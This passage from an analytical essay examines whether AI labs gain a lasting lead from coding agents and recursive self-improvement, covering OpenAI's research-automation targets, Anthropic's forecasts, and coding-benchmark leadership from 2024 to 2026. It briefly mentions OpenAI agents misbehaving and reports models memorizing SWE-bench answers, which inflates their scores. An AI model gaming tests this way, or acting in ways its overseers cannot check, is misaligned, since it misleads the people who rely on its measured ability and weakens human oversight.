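These are good reasons not to expect a sudden jump. But even a moderate speedup, like the one Narayanan sees in software releases, could help a leading lab stay ahead longer. AI research may also benefit more than Uber did, because a lab can test directly whether a new training method produces a better model, while Uber has to guess which features its customers will value.

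Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement seems to have shifted a little. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that even the arrival of recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual pattern of slow change. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. Still, one part of the lecture was titled "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit, STABL, which will study how likely recursive self-improvement is, among other things.

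### Self-improvement as a sales pitch

Some critics suspect that labs talk about recursive self-improvement because it impresses investors. A company that might build an AI capable of developing its own successors sounds more valuable than one that sells programming tools. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public on 1 June 2026, and published *When AI builds itself* three days later.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was sincere in calling for the option of a slowdown. The computer scientist Mark Riedl had complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train". Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called such posts "marketing gold". Start-ups can also profit from the idea of self-improving AI. *RSI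 Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the analyst Michael Spencer as observing that the latest huge early funding rounds went to companies working on self-improvement.

The same article quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who saw "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay. His description seems about right. Anthropic would have had the same commercial reason to publish the essay even if every word were true, so the timing can't show that it was false. Sergey Brin wrote the memo about catching up in agents for Google's staff, not for investors.

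Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic regards coding as just another market. American law punishes companies that mislead investors in a prospectus, so the claim deserves more weight than one made in a blog post. But a prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and nobody can yet prove this prediction wrong.

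Giansiracusa also objected that AI writing more of Anthropic's code suggests the technology is helpful, but not that it has made "a great leap". This objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. To show that a coding lead matters for the wider race, Anthropic would need evidence about the speed of its research.

### How a lab would act if coding were only a market

Spending alone doesn't show why a lab wants to win in coding. Suppose a lab can put $2 billion into either its coding agent or its video generator. The coding agent would bring in $3 billion and the video generator $2.5 billion. A lab that cares only about sales would choose coding, and so would a lab that also expects a better agent to speed up its research and values this at another $1 billion.

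Now suppose a price war cuts the revenue from the coding agent to $2 billion. The lab that cares only about sales moves its money to video. The other lab still values the coding investment at $3 billion, so it keeps investing in coding. The table lists this and other choices that could show which motive a lab has.

| Situation | A lab that sees only a market | A lab that expects a large research advantage |
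|---|---|---|
| A new model is ready and safe to sell | Sells it immediately | Keeps it in-house for a while |
| Compute runs short | Serves the customers who pay most | Reserves compute for its own researchers' agents |
| A rival developer wants to buy the best agent | Sells it | Refuses, or offers a weaker one |
| Staff choose which coding skills to improve | Pick the software that customers write | Pick the code used in AI research |
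| A price war removes the profit | Moves money elsewhere | Keeps investing |

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. A lab might do this to gain a research advantage, but safety testing or a shortage of compute could cause the same delay.

In May 2026, when compute was short, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more compute and said the deal would let it raise customers' usage limits. It has also sold Claude to Cursor, which trains a competing coding model. Both choices fit the view that coding is one profitable market among several. But Anthropic also tests how well each new Claude model can speed up training code, a skill that few ordinary customers need.

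A price war would be the most informative test of a lab's motive, because it would force the lab to choose between profit and research. Prices have fallen, but there hasn't been a price war yet, and coding still brings in so much money that a lab has good reason to invest in it with either motive.

### The view in between

Better coding agents may speed up a lab's research without giving it much of a lasting lead. On the narrow question of coding, this is a middle ground between *AI 2027* and the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a middle ground between the two is hard to find. This could happen for either of two reasons. First, research may soon run short of something agents can't supply. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, names data and compute, and Fist and Khan add that new ideas may become harder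 to find. In the simple model of the lead, this makes the feedback strength, k, small. Second, rivals may soon get the same benefit by buying the leader's agents, copying them or building their own, which makes the catch-up rate, s, large. In either case, a lab that came second in coding could recover.

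## What the labs have said they will automate, and by when

A lab that builds coding agents partly to speed up its own research has a reason to set targets for how much of that research to automate, and by when. OpenAI has publicly set two such targets. Anthropic expects AI to take over much of the same work, but its staff have mostly made forecasts. A target is better evidence that a lab wants automated research for reasons beyond selling coding agents, because a lab plans its spending around a target, whereas people can forecast something without trying to bring it about, or even while hoping it comes later.

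### OpenAI's two targets

OpenAI announced two targets for automating AI research in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of compute. The second target, set for March 2028, was a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own, which Pachocki called "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher".

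Pachocki warned that OpenAI might be quite wrong about the dates. Sam Altman, the chief executive, added that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably". Altman also wrote on X that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Even so, OpenAI seems to have organised its work around the targets. Altman called them the core thrust of its research programme. In March, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) put it first among the company's three main goals in *Built for broad benefit*, ahead of speeding up the economy and giving everyone a personal AI.

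The Information reported the day after the livestream that OpenAI had focused so heavily on coding partly to automate research, since models that code well could run experiments and do other parts of a researcher's job. This is fairly direct evidence that OpenAI wants good coding agents for more than the revenue.

### How the definitions changed

Altman said in the livestream that people used the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) in too many ways. He thought it would be more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher and "define what that means". But OpenAI has described both targets differently at different times.

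In October 2025, Pachocki described the intern as a system that would make OpenAI's researchers faster. By March 2026, according to Heaven, OpenAI was describing an autonomous intern that could handle tasks of a few days. In September, OpenAI defined it as a system able to "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI was already using the few-days standard in March, so it didn't invent it at the last minute to fit its results, but it had replaced "autonomous" with "under human direction".

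The change from effect to ability matters more. Suppose an agent can do a three-day task, but a researcher has to spend two days writing the instructions and another checking the result. The agent would meet the September definition but save the researcher no time. OpenAI also wrote in September that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, but it presented this as an impression that many of its staff shared and said its data were consistent with that impression.

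To meet the few-days standard, models would have to handle much longer tasks than they could in October 2025, when Pachocki said they could do tasks that take people about five hours. A three-day task takes about 24 working hours, nearly five times as long. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic estimate that the length of tasks models can reliably complete has recently been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Models would get from five hours to 24 in about nine months at the faster rate, in time for September, but would need about 16 months at the slower one. So OpenAI was betting that the faster trend would hold and that it would carry over from benchmark tasks to real research.

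OpenAI's description of its automated researcher has also become less demanding. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would be fully automated. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote only that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its staff. By September, OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input (*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

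OpenAI may have weakened its target because the original looked too hard, or because it did not want full automation. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be dangerous and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. Either way, it is now hard to tell what would count as missing the target. By August 2026, agents were already working more hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation. Someone counting hours could therefore have declared the June version of the target met 19 months early, while someone who took "fully automated" literally would have said OpenAI was nowhere near it.

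### Whether OpenAI met the first target

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern target. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that the announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another case of its agents misbehaving.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) made the main objection, which was that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result itself, and that nobody outside the company could check the work. Gear Live thought the numbers were probably accurate, but that most of them measured how much the staff used agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* made a similar point about the agents' working time, which measures how much work OpenAI hands over rather than how many researchers the agents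 could replace.

OpenAI published some evidence about whether agents succeed. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to agents, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates had generally risen since January, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help.

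These results don't contradict the announcement. An intern working under human direction can receive help, and a system that fails at half of its shorter tasks may still finish some long ones. But the definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system could arguably satisfy it by completing anywhere from one in ten to nine in ten of its three-day tasks. OpenAI's claim is probably true, but it gives little information about how useful the intern is.

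A target with a pass mark would have been more informative. OpenAI could have listed 100 research tasks in advance, each taking a person two to five days, and required its agents to do 60 of them acceptably with at most an hour of supervision per task. Outside researchers could have judged the results. Gear Live suggests the simpler check of watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. That is closer to what rivals care about, but OpenAI's compute has also grown, so faster releases wouldn't show how much the agents had contributed.

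### Anthropic's forecasts

Favaro and Clark's June 2026 essay for Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, includes a timeline of how the company's staff work. The last stage, in which agents build and train new models themselves, is dated "20XX?". Favaro and Clark call this stage "not inevitable". They think the evidence points towards a future in which AI does most of the development while people still set research directions and judge the results.

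They do give dates for some smaller steps. If the trend in task length continues, they think that by the end of 2026 models could do tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. In mid-2026, they judged Claude's code to be roughly as good as their colleagues' and expected it to be better within the year. Once the quality is equal, they expect people to stop writing code and only review it.

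Clark's own forecast, a chance of over 60% that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028, is much bolder. Clark told Axios that a person would ask the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously". This is a higher bar than OpenAI's for March 2028, at least in the June version, so OpenAI's earlier date does not mean that it expected faster progress than Clark does.

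Anthropic seems to be counting on automated research, even though it prefers forecasts and has set no public deadline. Willison (2026) quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, which predicts that Claude will discover "compute multipliers" (improvements that get more capability out of the same compute) "entirely by itself", and that their number will then grow faster and faster. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, self-improvement is also the core of the business plan.

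The table compares the two labs' main statements.

| Lab | Statement | Date | Deadline | How to judge success | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Target: an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some of a few days; no pass mark | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI | Target: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Delivers larger research projects autonomously; later descriptions add human supervision | Not yet due; OpenAI reported "strong progress" in September |
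| OpenAI | Belief: AI may do a significant fraction of research | June 2026 | March 2028 | Unclear, since the fraction could refer to hours, tasks or results | Not yet due |
| Anthropic | Forecast: Claude writes better code than staff | June 2026 | "Within the year" | Opinion of Anthropic's staff | About equal when Anthropic made the forecast |
| Anthropic (Clark) | Forecast: over 60% chance that a model fully trains its successor | May 2026 | End of 2028 | Builds a better version of itself with no human help | Not yet due |
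| Anthropic | Expectation: AI could design and develop its own successor | June 2026 | None | Does so with full autonomy | Not reached when Anthropic published the essay |

### Google and the start-ups

At Google, Sergey Brin has said he wants AI that improves itself. But the instruction in his memo is to urgently catch up with a competitor in agents. Google could fully catch up and still leave most of its research to people.

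Start-ups working on self-improvement have also raised large sums, but not all of them plan to automate AI research. Noeri, for example, plans to build models that keep learning after release, according to a company description quoted by Clark. Most models stop learning once training ends. Noeri's researchers have worked on models that learn from their own mistakes, and on a small model that directs a team of other models and tools.

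A model like this could get better at a customer's work without designing an experiment or training a successor. It would improve itself in some sense, but it wouldn't do what OpenAI wants from an automated researcher. If Noeri's approach worked, it might still threaten the large labs, because the company reports that its small model can get better results than frontier models by directing the others, at a fraction of the cost.

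### What a public target does in a race

A public target can help a lab raise money. In the October 2025 livestream, Altman discussed the research targets and then OpenAI's infrastructure commitments of about $1.4 trillion, and said the company would need much more if the research succeeded. The prospect of an automated researcher gives investors a reason to pay for more compute than today's customers need. A public target may also attract researchers who want to work on the problem.

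*奥特曼押注2028* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI published its June plan on the day it confidentially filed to go public. The article argues that OpenAI tends to publish a grand vision whenever it takes a major corporate step. The October targets fit this pattern, since OpenAI announced them with its new corporate structure. OpenAI probably had investors in mind, but it also appears to have directed its research towards the targets.

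Setting a date also commits the lab to some extent. Managers can use it to choose between projects, and Pachocki said that OpenAI planned and organised its work around these dates. But OpenAI would face few consequences for missing a target that it had already warned it might miss. It also paused some training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, even though the September deadline was close.

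Rivals may respond to a target too. Suppose a competitor plans to have an automated researcher by March 2029, then hears that OpenAI is aiming for March 2028. If it believes the date, it must expect OpenAI's research to run faster than its own for a year. It might spend more to bring its plan forward, and OpenAI might then do the same. If the competitor already expected OpenAI to succeed in 2028, the announcement changes very little. Clark's forecast, made about six months after the livestream, suggests that at least one senior person at Anthropic wouldn't find OpenAI's date surprising.

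The vague definitions probably make this worse. A competitor that can't tell whether OpenAI means a fully automated researcher or a helpful assistant may feel it has to prepare for the first. When OpenAI announces that it has met one target on time, the next one becomes easier to believe. OpenAI therefore has a reason to judge its own progress generously, and its competitors have to decide how to react without being able to check its claims.

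### Public warning and safety research

OpenAI said it published its targets because the public should know about plans with such large potential effects. When it released its data in September, a member of the OpenAI team wrote that by default only people inside a few labs would see recursive self-improvement happening, and asked other AI companies to publish similar data. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

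The idea that OpenAI discloses its plans in order to warn people deserves to be taken seriously, because OpenAI also published figures that made its agents look less impressive, including how often people had to step in. But a wish to warn people doesn't explain why it set a target, since a lab can warn people with forecasts and regular measurements. Anthropic has promised to publish detailed information about how much AI speeds up its work, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the company planned to discuss recursive self-improvement with lawmakers.

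The other stated reason is safety research. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is a hard research problem and that researchers will need AI's help to make fast progress on it. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can help. It had a team of Claude agents work on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in a week of work. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

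In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn considers this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki also hoped in the essay that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards.

The argument can work only if automation speeds up safety research more than it speeds up everything else. Suppose a lab is 18 months of ordinary work away from a dangerous system and needs 24 months of safety work before it can control one. Without agents, the safety work finishes six months too late. If agents double the speed of both, the dangerous system arrives after 9 months and the safety work finishes after 12, which is still too late. If the lab gives most of its agents to safety, so that safety work goes three times as fast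 and other work goes one and a half times as fast, the safety work finishes after 8 months and the dangerous system arrives after 12.

So the safety case depends on how a lab divides its agents and compute, which OpenAI's March 2028 target doesn't specify. OpenAI has acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and has promised to slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough. If the safety work isn't ready by then, OpenAI will have to miss its target or break that promise.

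## Who has led on coding benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024, Anthropic has led coding benchmarks more often than any other lab, but OpenAI or Google usually caught up within about three months. If a lead in coding helps a lab extend that lead, the same lab should stay ahead for longer and by wider margins over time. It isn't clear that OpenAI and Google take any longer to catch up now than they did in late 2024.

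### How SWE-bench Verified works

For most of this period, labs reported their coding skill on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code as it was before the original programmers' fix. After the agent edits the code, the benchmark runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the agent solved the problem. The second set passed both before and after, so it checks whether the agent broke something else. The agent has to pass both sets to solve a problem, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

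The original SWE-bench included many unfair problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test passed only if the new code produced a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 problems, with three of them reading each one. It removed the 68.3% in which at least one developer found a serious fault and chose 500 of the rest.

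OpenAI kept as many long problems as it could, but its reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes. A high score therefore mainly shows that an agent is good at small repairs.

### How often the lead changed hands

OpenAI and Anthropic started with almost equal scores. When OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.4%, and an upgrade in October raised that to 49%. SiliconANGLE (2024) was already calling the competition over coding models an arms race at the time.

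The table shows the records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set from then on, using the main score each lab announced with the model. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, lists the same figures for four of the Claude models.

| Date | Model | Lab | Score | Points above the previous record | Days before another lab went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | 49.0% | – | 101 |
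| 31 Jan 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI | 49.3% | 0.3 | 24 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 62.3% | 13.0 | 29 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 63.8% | 1.5 | 22 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 5.3 | 36 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 72.7% | 3.6 | 77 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.5% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 74.9% | 0.4 | 53 |
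| 29 Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% | 2.3 | 51 |
| 19 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 77.9% | 0.7 | 5 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% | 3.0 | Still ahead in February 2026 |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners | Anthropic | 93.9% | 13.0 | – |

The lead changed hands nine times in 13 months. Anthropic held it for 258 of those 398 days, OpenAI for 118 and Google for 22, so CodingFleet overstates Claude's record when it says Claude led at every competitive milestone. Anthropic's first four spells in front lasted 101, 29, 77 and 51 days. If being ahead helped a lab stay ahead, those spells should have grown longer. Anthropic's fifth spell had lasted 91 days when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and there was little competition on it after that.

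The answer depends on how leads are counted. Each of the 500 problems is worth 0.2 points, so o3-mini went ahead by one or two problems. If leads of less than one point don't count, three of OpenAI's four spells disappear and the lead changes hands only three times. Anthropic then has one spell of 154 days and a second that had lasted 277 days by February 2026. That looks like a growing lead, although it rests on just two spells.

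The ranking also depends on whether a model counts from its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for an early version of o3 in December 2024, four months before it released the model. If models count from their announcement, OpenAI led for five straight months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never led.

The margins don't grow steadily. Two gains of 13 points stand out, and the second is more impressive because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the share of unsolved problems by about a quarter, from 50.7% to 37.7%, while Mythos Preview cut it by two thirds, from 19.1% to 6.1%.

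### The jump in mid-2026 and how quickly it shrank

By early 2026, the labs were using harder tests. SWE-bench Pro works like SWE-bench Verified but is less familiar to the models. Terminal-Bench consists of multi-step jobs at the command line, such as configuring a system. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, checks whether an agent's code works and whether it would meet the standards of a well-run software project.

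OpenAI did better on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench than it had on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2-Codex took first place on SWE-bench Pro in December 2025 with 56.4% and scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached 77.3% on Terminal-Bench. AI Paper Delta's *GPT-5.3-Codex* notes that OpenAI was claiming the lead on Terminal-Bench at the time, while Anthropic claimed it on SWE-bench. So for several months, each lab could cite a benchmark to support calling its model the best at coding.

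In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which took a large lead on almost every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had led for 47 days by CodingFleet's count. The next table compares the top model on each test with the best model from any other lab in the same set of results.

| Date | Test | Best model | Best model from another lab | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
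| June 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | Fable 5, 80.3% | GPT-5.5, 58.6% | 21.7 |
| June 2026 | APEX-SWE | Fable 5, 65.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 41.5% | 24.0 |
| June 2026 | FrontierCode, first version | Fable 5, 29.3% | GPT-5.5, 5.7% | 23.6 |
| June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5, 88.0% | GPT-5.5, 83.4% | 4.6 |
| September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% | Fable 5.1, 55.8% | 2.1 |
| September 2026 | FrontierCode 1.1, main set | Fable 5, 53.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3% | 0.2 |
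| September 2026 | DeepSWE 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra, 74.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% | 0.3 |
| September 2026 | Coding Agent Index | Fable 5.1, 70 | GPT-6 Astra, 67 | 3 |
| November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 5.2, 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% | 6.3 |
| November 2026 | FrontierSWE 2 | Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | 4.4 |

The June margins are the best evidence that Anthropic was pulling away, and some come from outside Anthropic. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 beat Anthropic's previous model by 20 points on Mercor's own test, the largest jump Mercor had recorded between consecutive frontier releases.

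Three months later, most of this advantage had gone. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives results from its Coding Agent Index, which runs each model inside its own lab's coding tool. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5 on this index 86 days after Fable 5's release, at less than half the cost per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same. Anthropic still led, but only because it had just released Fable 5.1.

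The November margins are wider again. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares its new model with GPT-6 Astra, which was two months old, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. On FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%, 10.4 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out within days of it. Anthropic went from well behind to well ahead on that test in about ten weeks, so a three-month lead in this field is not safe.

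Percentages from different tests can't be combined into one trend, so comparing how long other labs took to catch up is more useful. Another lab matched Anthropic's leading model after 101 days in the winter of 2024–25, then after 29, 77 and 51 days during 2025. OpenAI took 86 days to match Fable 5. These catch-up times show no clear increase.

However, the simple model measures the lead in months of ordinary progress, and labs may now make more progress each month. If they were moving one and a half times as fast in mid-2026 as in late 2024, 86 days would equal 129 days at the earlier pace, somewhat more than 101. The record is therefore compatible with a lead that grows slowly, but much harder to reconcile with one that doubles every few months.

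### Faults in the benchmark

Some of the gains on SWE-bench Verified did not reflect better coding skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved reliably in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so an agent that fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

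That makes 82 faulty problems out of 500. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Opus 4.5 scored just below this, at 80.9%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which required solving at least 51 of the faulty problems. A model might do that by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original fix.

OpenAI found that models had memorized material from the benchmark. It used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all three could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number. In a separate case, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. These projects are public, so their fixes end up in labs' training data.

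Models from all three labs had seen some of the answers, so memorization doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic came first. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points each model gained this way, and a difference of two or three points in those gains would reorder most of the 2025 table.

OpenAI also had an interest in replacing SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic led on that benchmark at the time, and OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where one of its own models had taken first place two months earlier. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, has also reviewed the problems in SWE-bench Verified and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

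Even a faultless test with 500 problems would leave the order uncertain, because at a score near 80%, chance alone can move the result by about 3.5 points in either direction. Comparing two models on the same problems removes only some of this noise. Mercor's test is less precise, with a margin of error of about 6 points on each score. Most of the leads in 2025 could have been due to chance, but Fable 5's 24-point lead is far too large for that.

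### Who ran the tests, and with what software

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, which benchmark researchers call a scaffold. OpenAI found that GPT-4's score on an easier set of SWE-bench problems ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. Better models depend less on the scaffold, but CodeSOTA gives an example of a model that scored 81% with an agent scaffold and 69% without one.

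Labs choose the scaffold, the software around the model, for their own announcements, so part of a lead may come from a better scaffold. OpenLM lists results from mid-2025 in which three models used the same scaffold, OpenHands. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 72.6%, GPT-5 scored 72.5% and Anthropic's August model scored 72.1%. The three labs were within half a point of one another, and xAI, which scored highest, doesn't appear in the table of records. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that their main leaderboard mixes very different systems, and they run a separate comparison of the models themselves.

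A lab's researchers use the whole agent, both the model and the software around it, so holding the software constant isn't necessarily a fairer way to compare labs in this race. In September 2025, the Interconnects essay reported wide differences between Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot even when all three ran the same Claude model. If Anthropic is unusually good at building the software around a model, its researchers benefit from that too. The Coding Agent Index is therefore probably the most relevant of these tests, and Anthropic led it by 3 points in September.

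Labs also decide which results to publish and how to run the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* discloses in a footnote that the model received extra instructions on FrontierCode to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI took these instructions largely from Codex and says it didn't tune them for the test. But FrontierCode rewards these habits, and the model finished only 0.2 points behind the leader. Fable 5.1 came first on the Coding Agent Index, but OpenAI's table has no score for it there, possibly because the model was only a day old. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0 at a very high effort setting but gives Gemini 4 Carbon's score at medium effort.

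### Release dates and models kept in-house

A model's release date is weak evidence of when the lab first had the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 2 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). If OpenAI had needed another month of safety testing, Anthropic would have had an undisputed lead for a month, even though neither lab would have been any better or worse at building models.

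The gap between having a model and selling it was larger for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had it by March 2026, when the company asked 130 of them how much it helped with their work. A limited group of partners got it in April. The general public waited another two months for Fable 5, whose underlying model Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

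OpenAI took 86 days to catch up counting from Fable 5's release, about five months counting from the partners' access to Mythos Preview, and nearly six counting from the March survey. But OpenAI's researchers presumably had GPT-6 Astra before September too, and outsiders can't work out the true gap without knowing how long before. A lab that wants to speed up its research cares about the gap between in-house models, which public benchmarks measure badly.

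### Whether the best lab at coding is also the best overall

If coding skill soon improves everything else a lab makes, the leader in coding should also lead in general ability. One way to check this is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

Anthropic led in coding, on and off, for about 20 months before it regained the general lead. ProPakistani reports that Fable 5 took first place on the index in June 2026 with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. No Anthropic model had been first since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, but Anthropic had held the record on SWE-bench Verified for most of the time in between.

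Anthropic reached the top of the general index just as its agents were taking over most of its coding. This timing is consistent with the view that coding is decisive but its benefits took time to arrive. The agents did little of Anthropic's research in 2024, so they could hardly have improved its models' other skills then. More funding and compute could also explain the timing.

The general lead didn't last, so the following months don't settle the question. In September, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering with 167 to 164. OpenAI's overall lead came from subjects such as mathematics, where it set a record of 170.

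These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4. The leader can also change with the index. OpenAI's own release page for GPT-6 Astra includes another general measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Fable 5.1 was ahead, 65.7 to 61.2.

By November, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top of its index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields they consider especially valuable, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, even though they judged Astra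 bad at software engineering.

A lab can evidently build the best general model, or one of the two best, without having the best coding agent. But OpenAI's researchers were using agents nearly as good as Anthropic's throughout these months, so OpenAI's success doesn't show how a lab would do with much worse ones. Google's results come closer to showing that. Gemini 4 Carbon was 8 points behind Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, yet it ranked above every OpenAI model on Artificial Analysis' general index before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared.

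## Does skill at coding carry over to AI research?

Skill at coding carries over well to the parts of AI research where someone has already set the goal and a computer can check the result. Agents now build, run and repair experiments, and do some of this work better than skilled people. They are much weaker at choosing what to study and judging whether a result is worth anything, so for now even the lab with the best coding agent needs people to direct its research.

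### Measuring ability by task length

The best-known measure of agents' ability is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The human time is a measure of the tasks' difficulty, and agents usually finish them several times faster than a person would.

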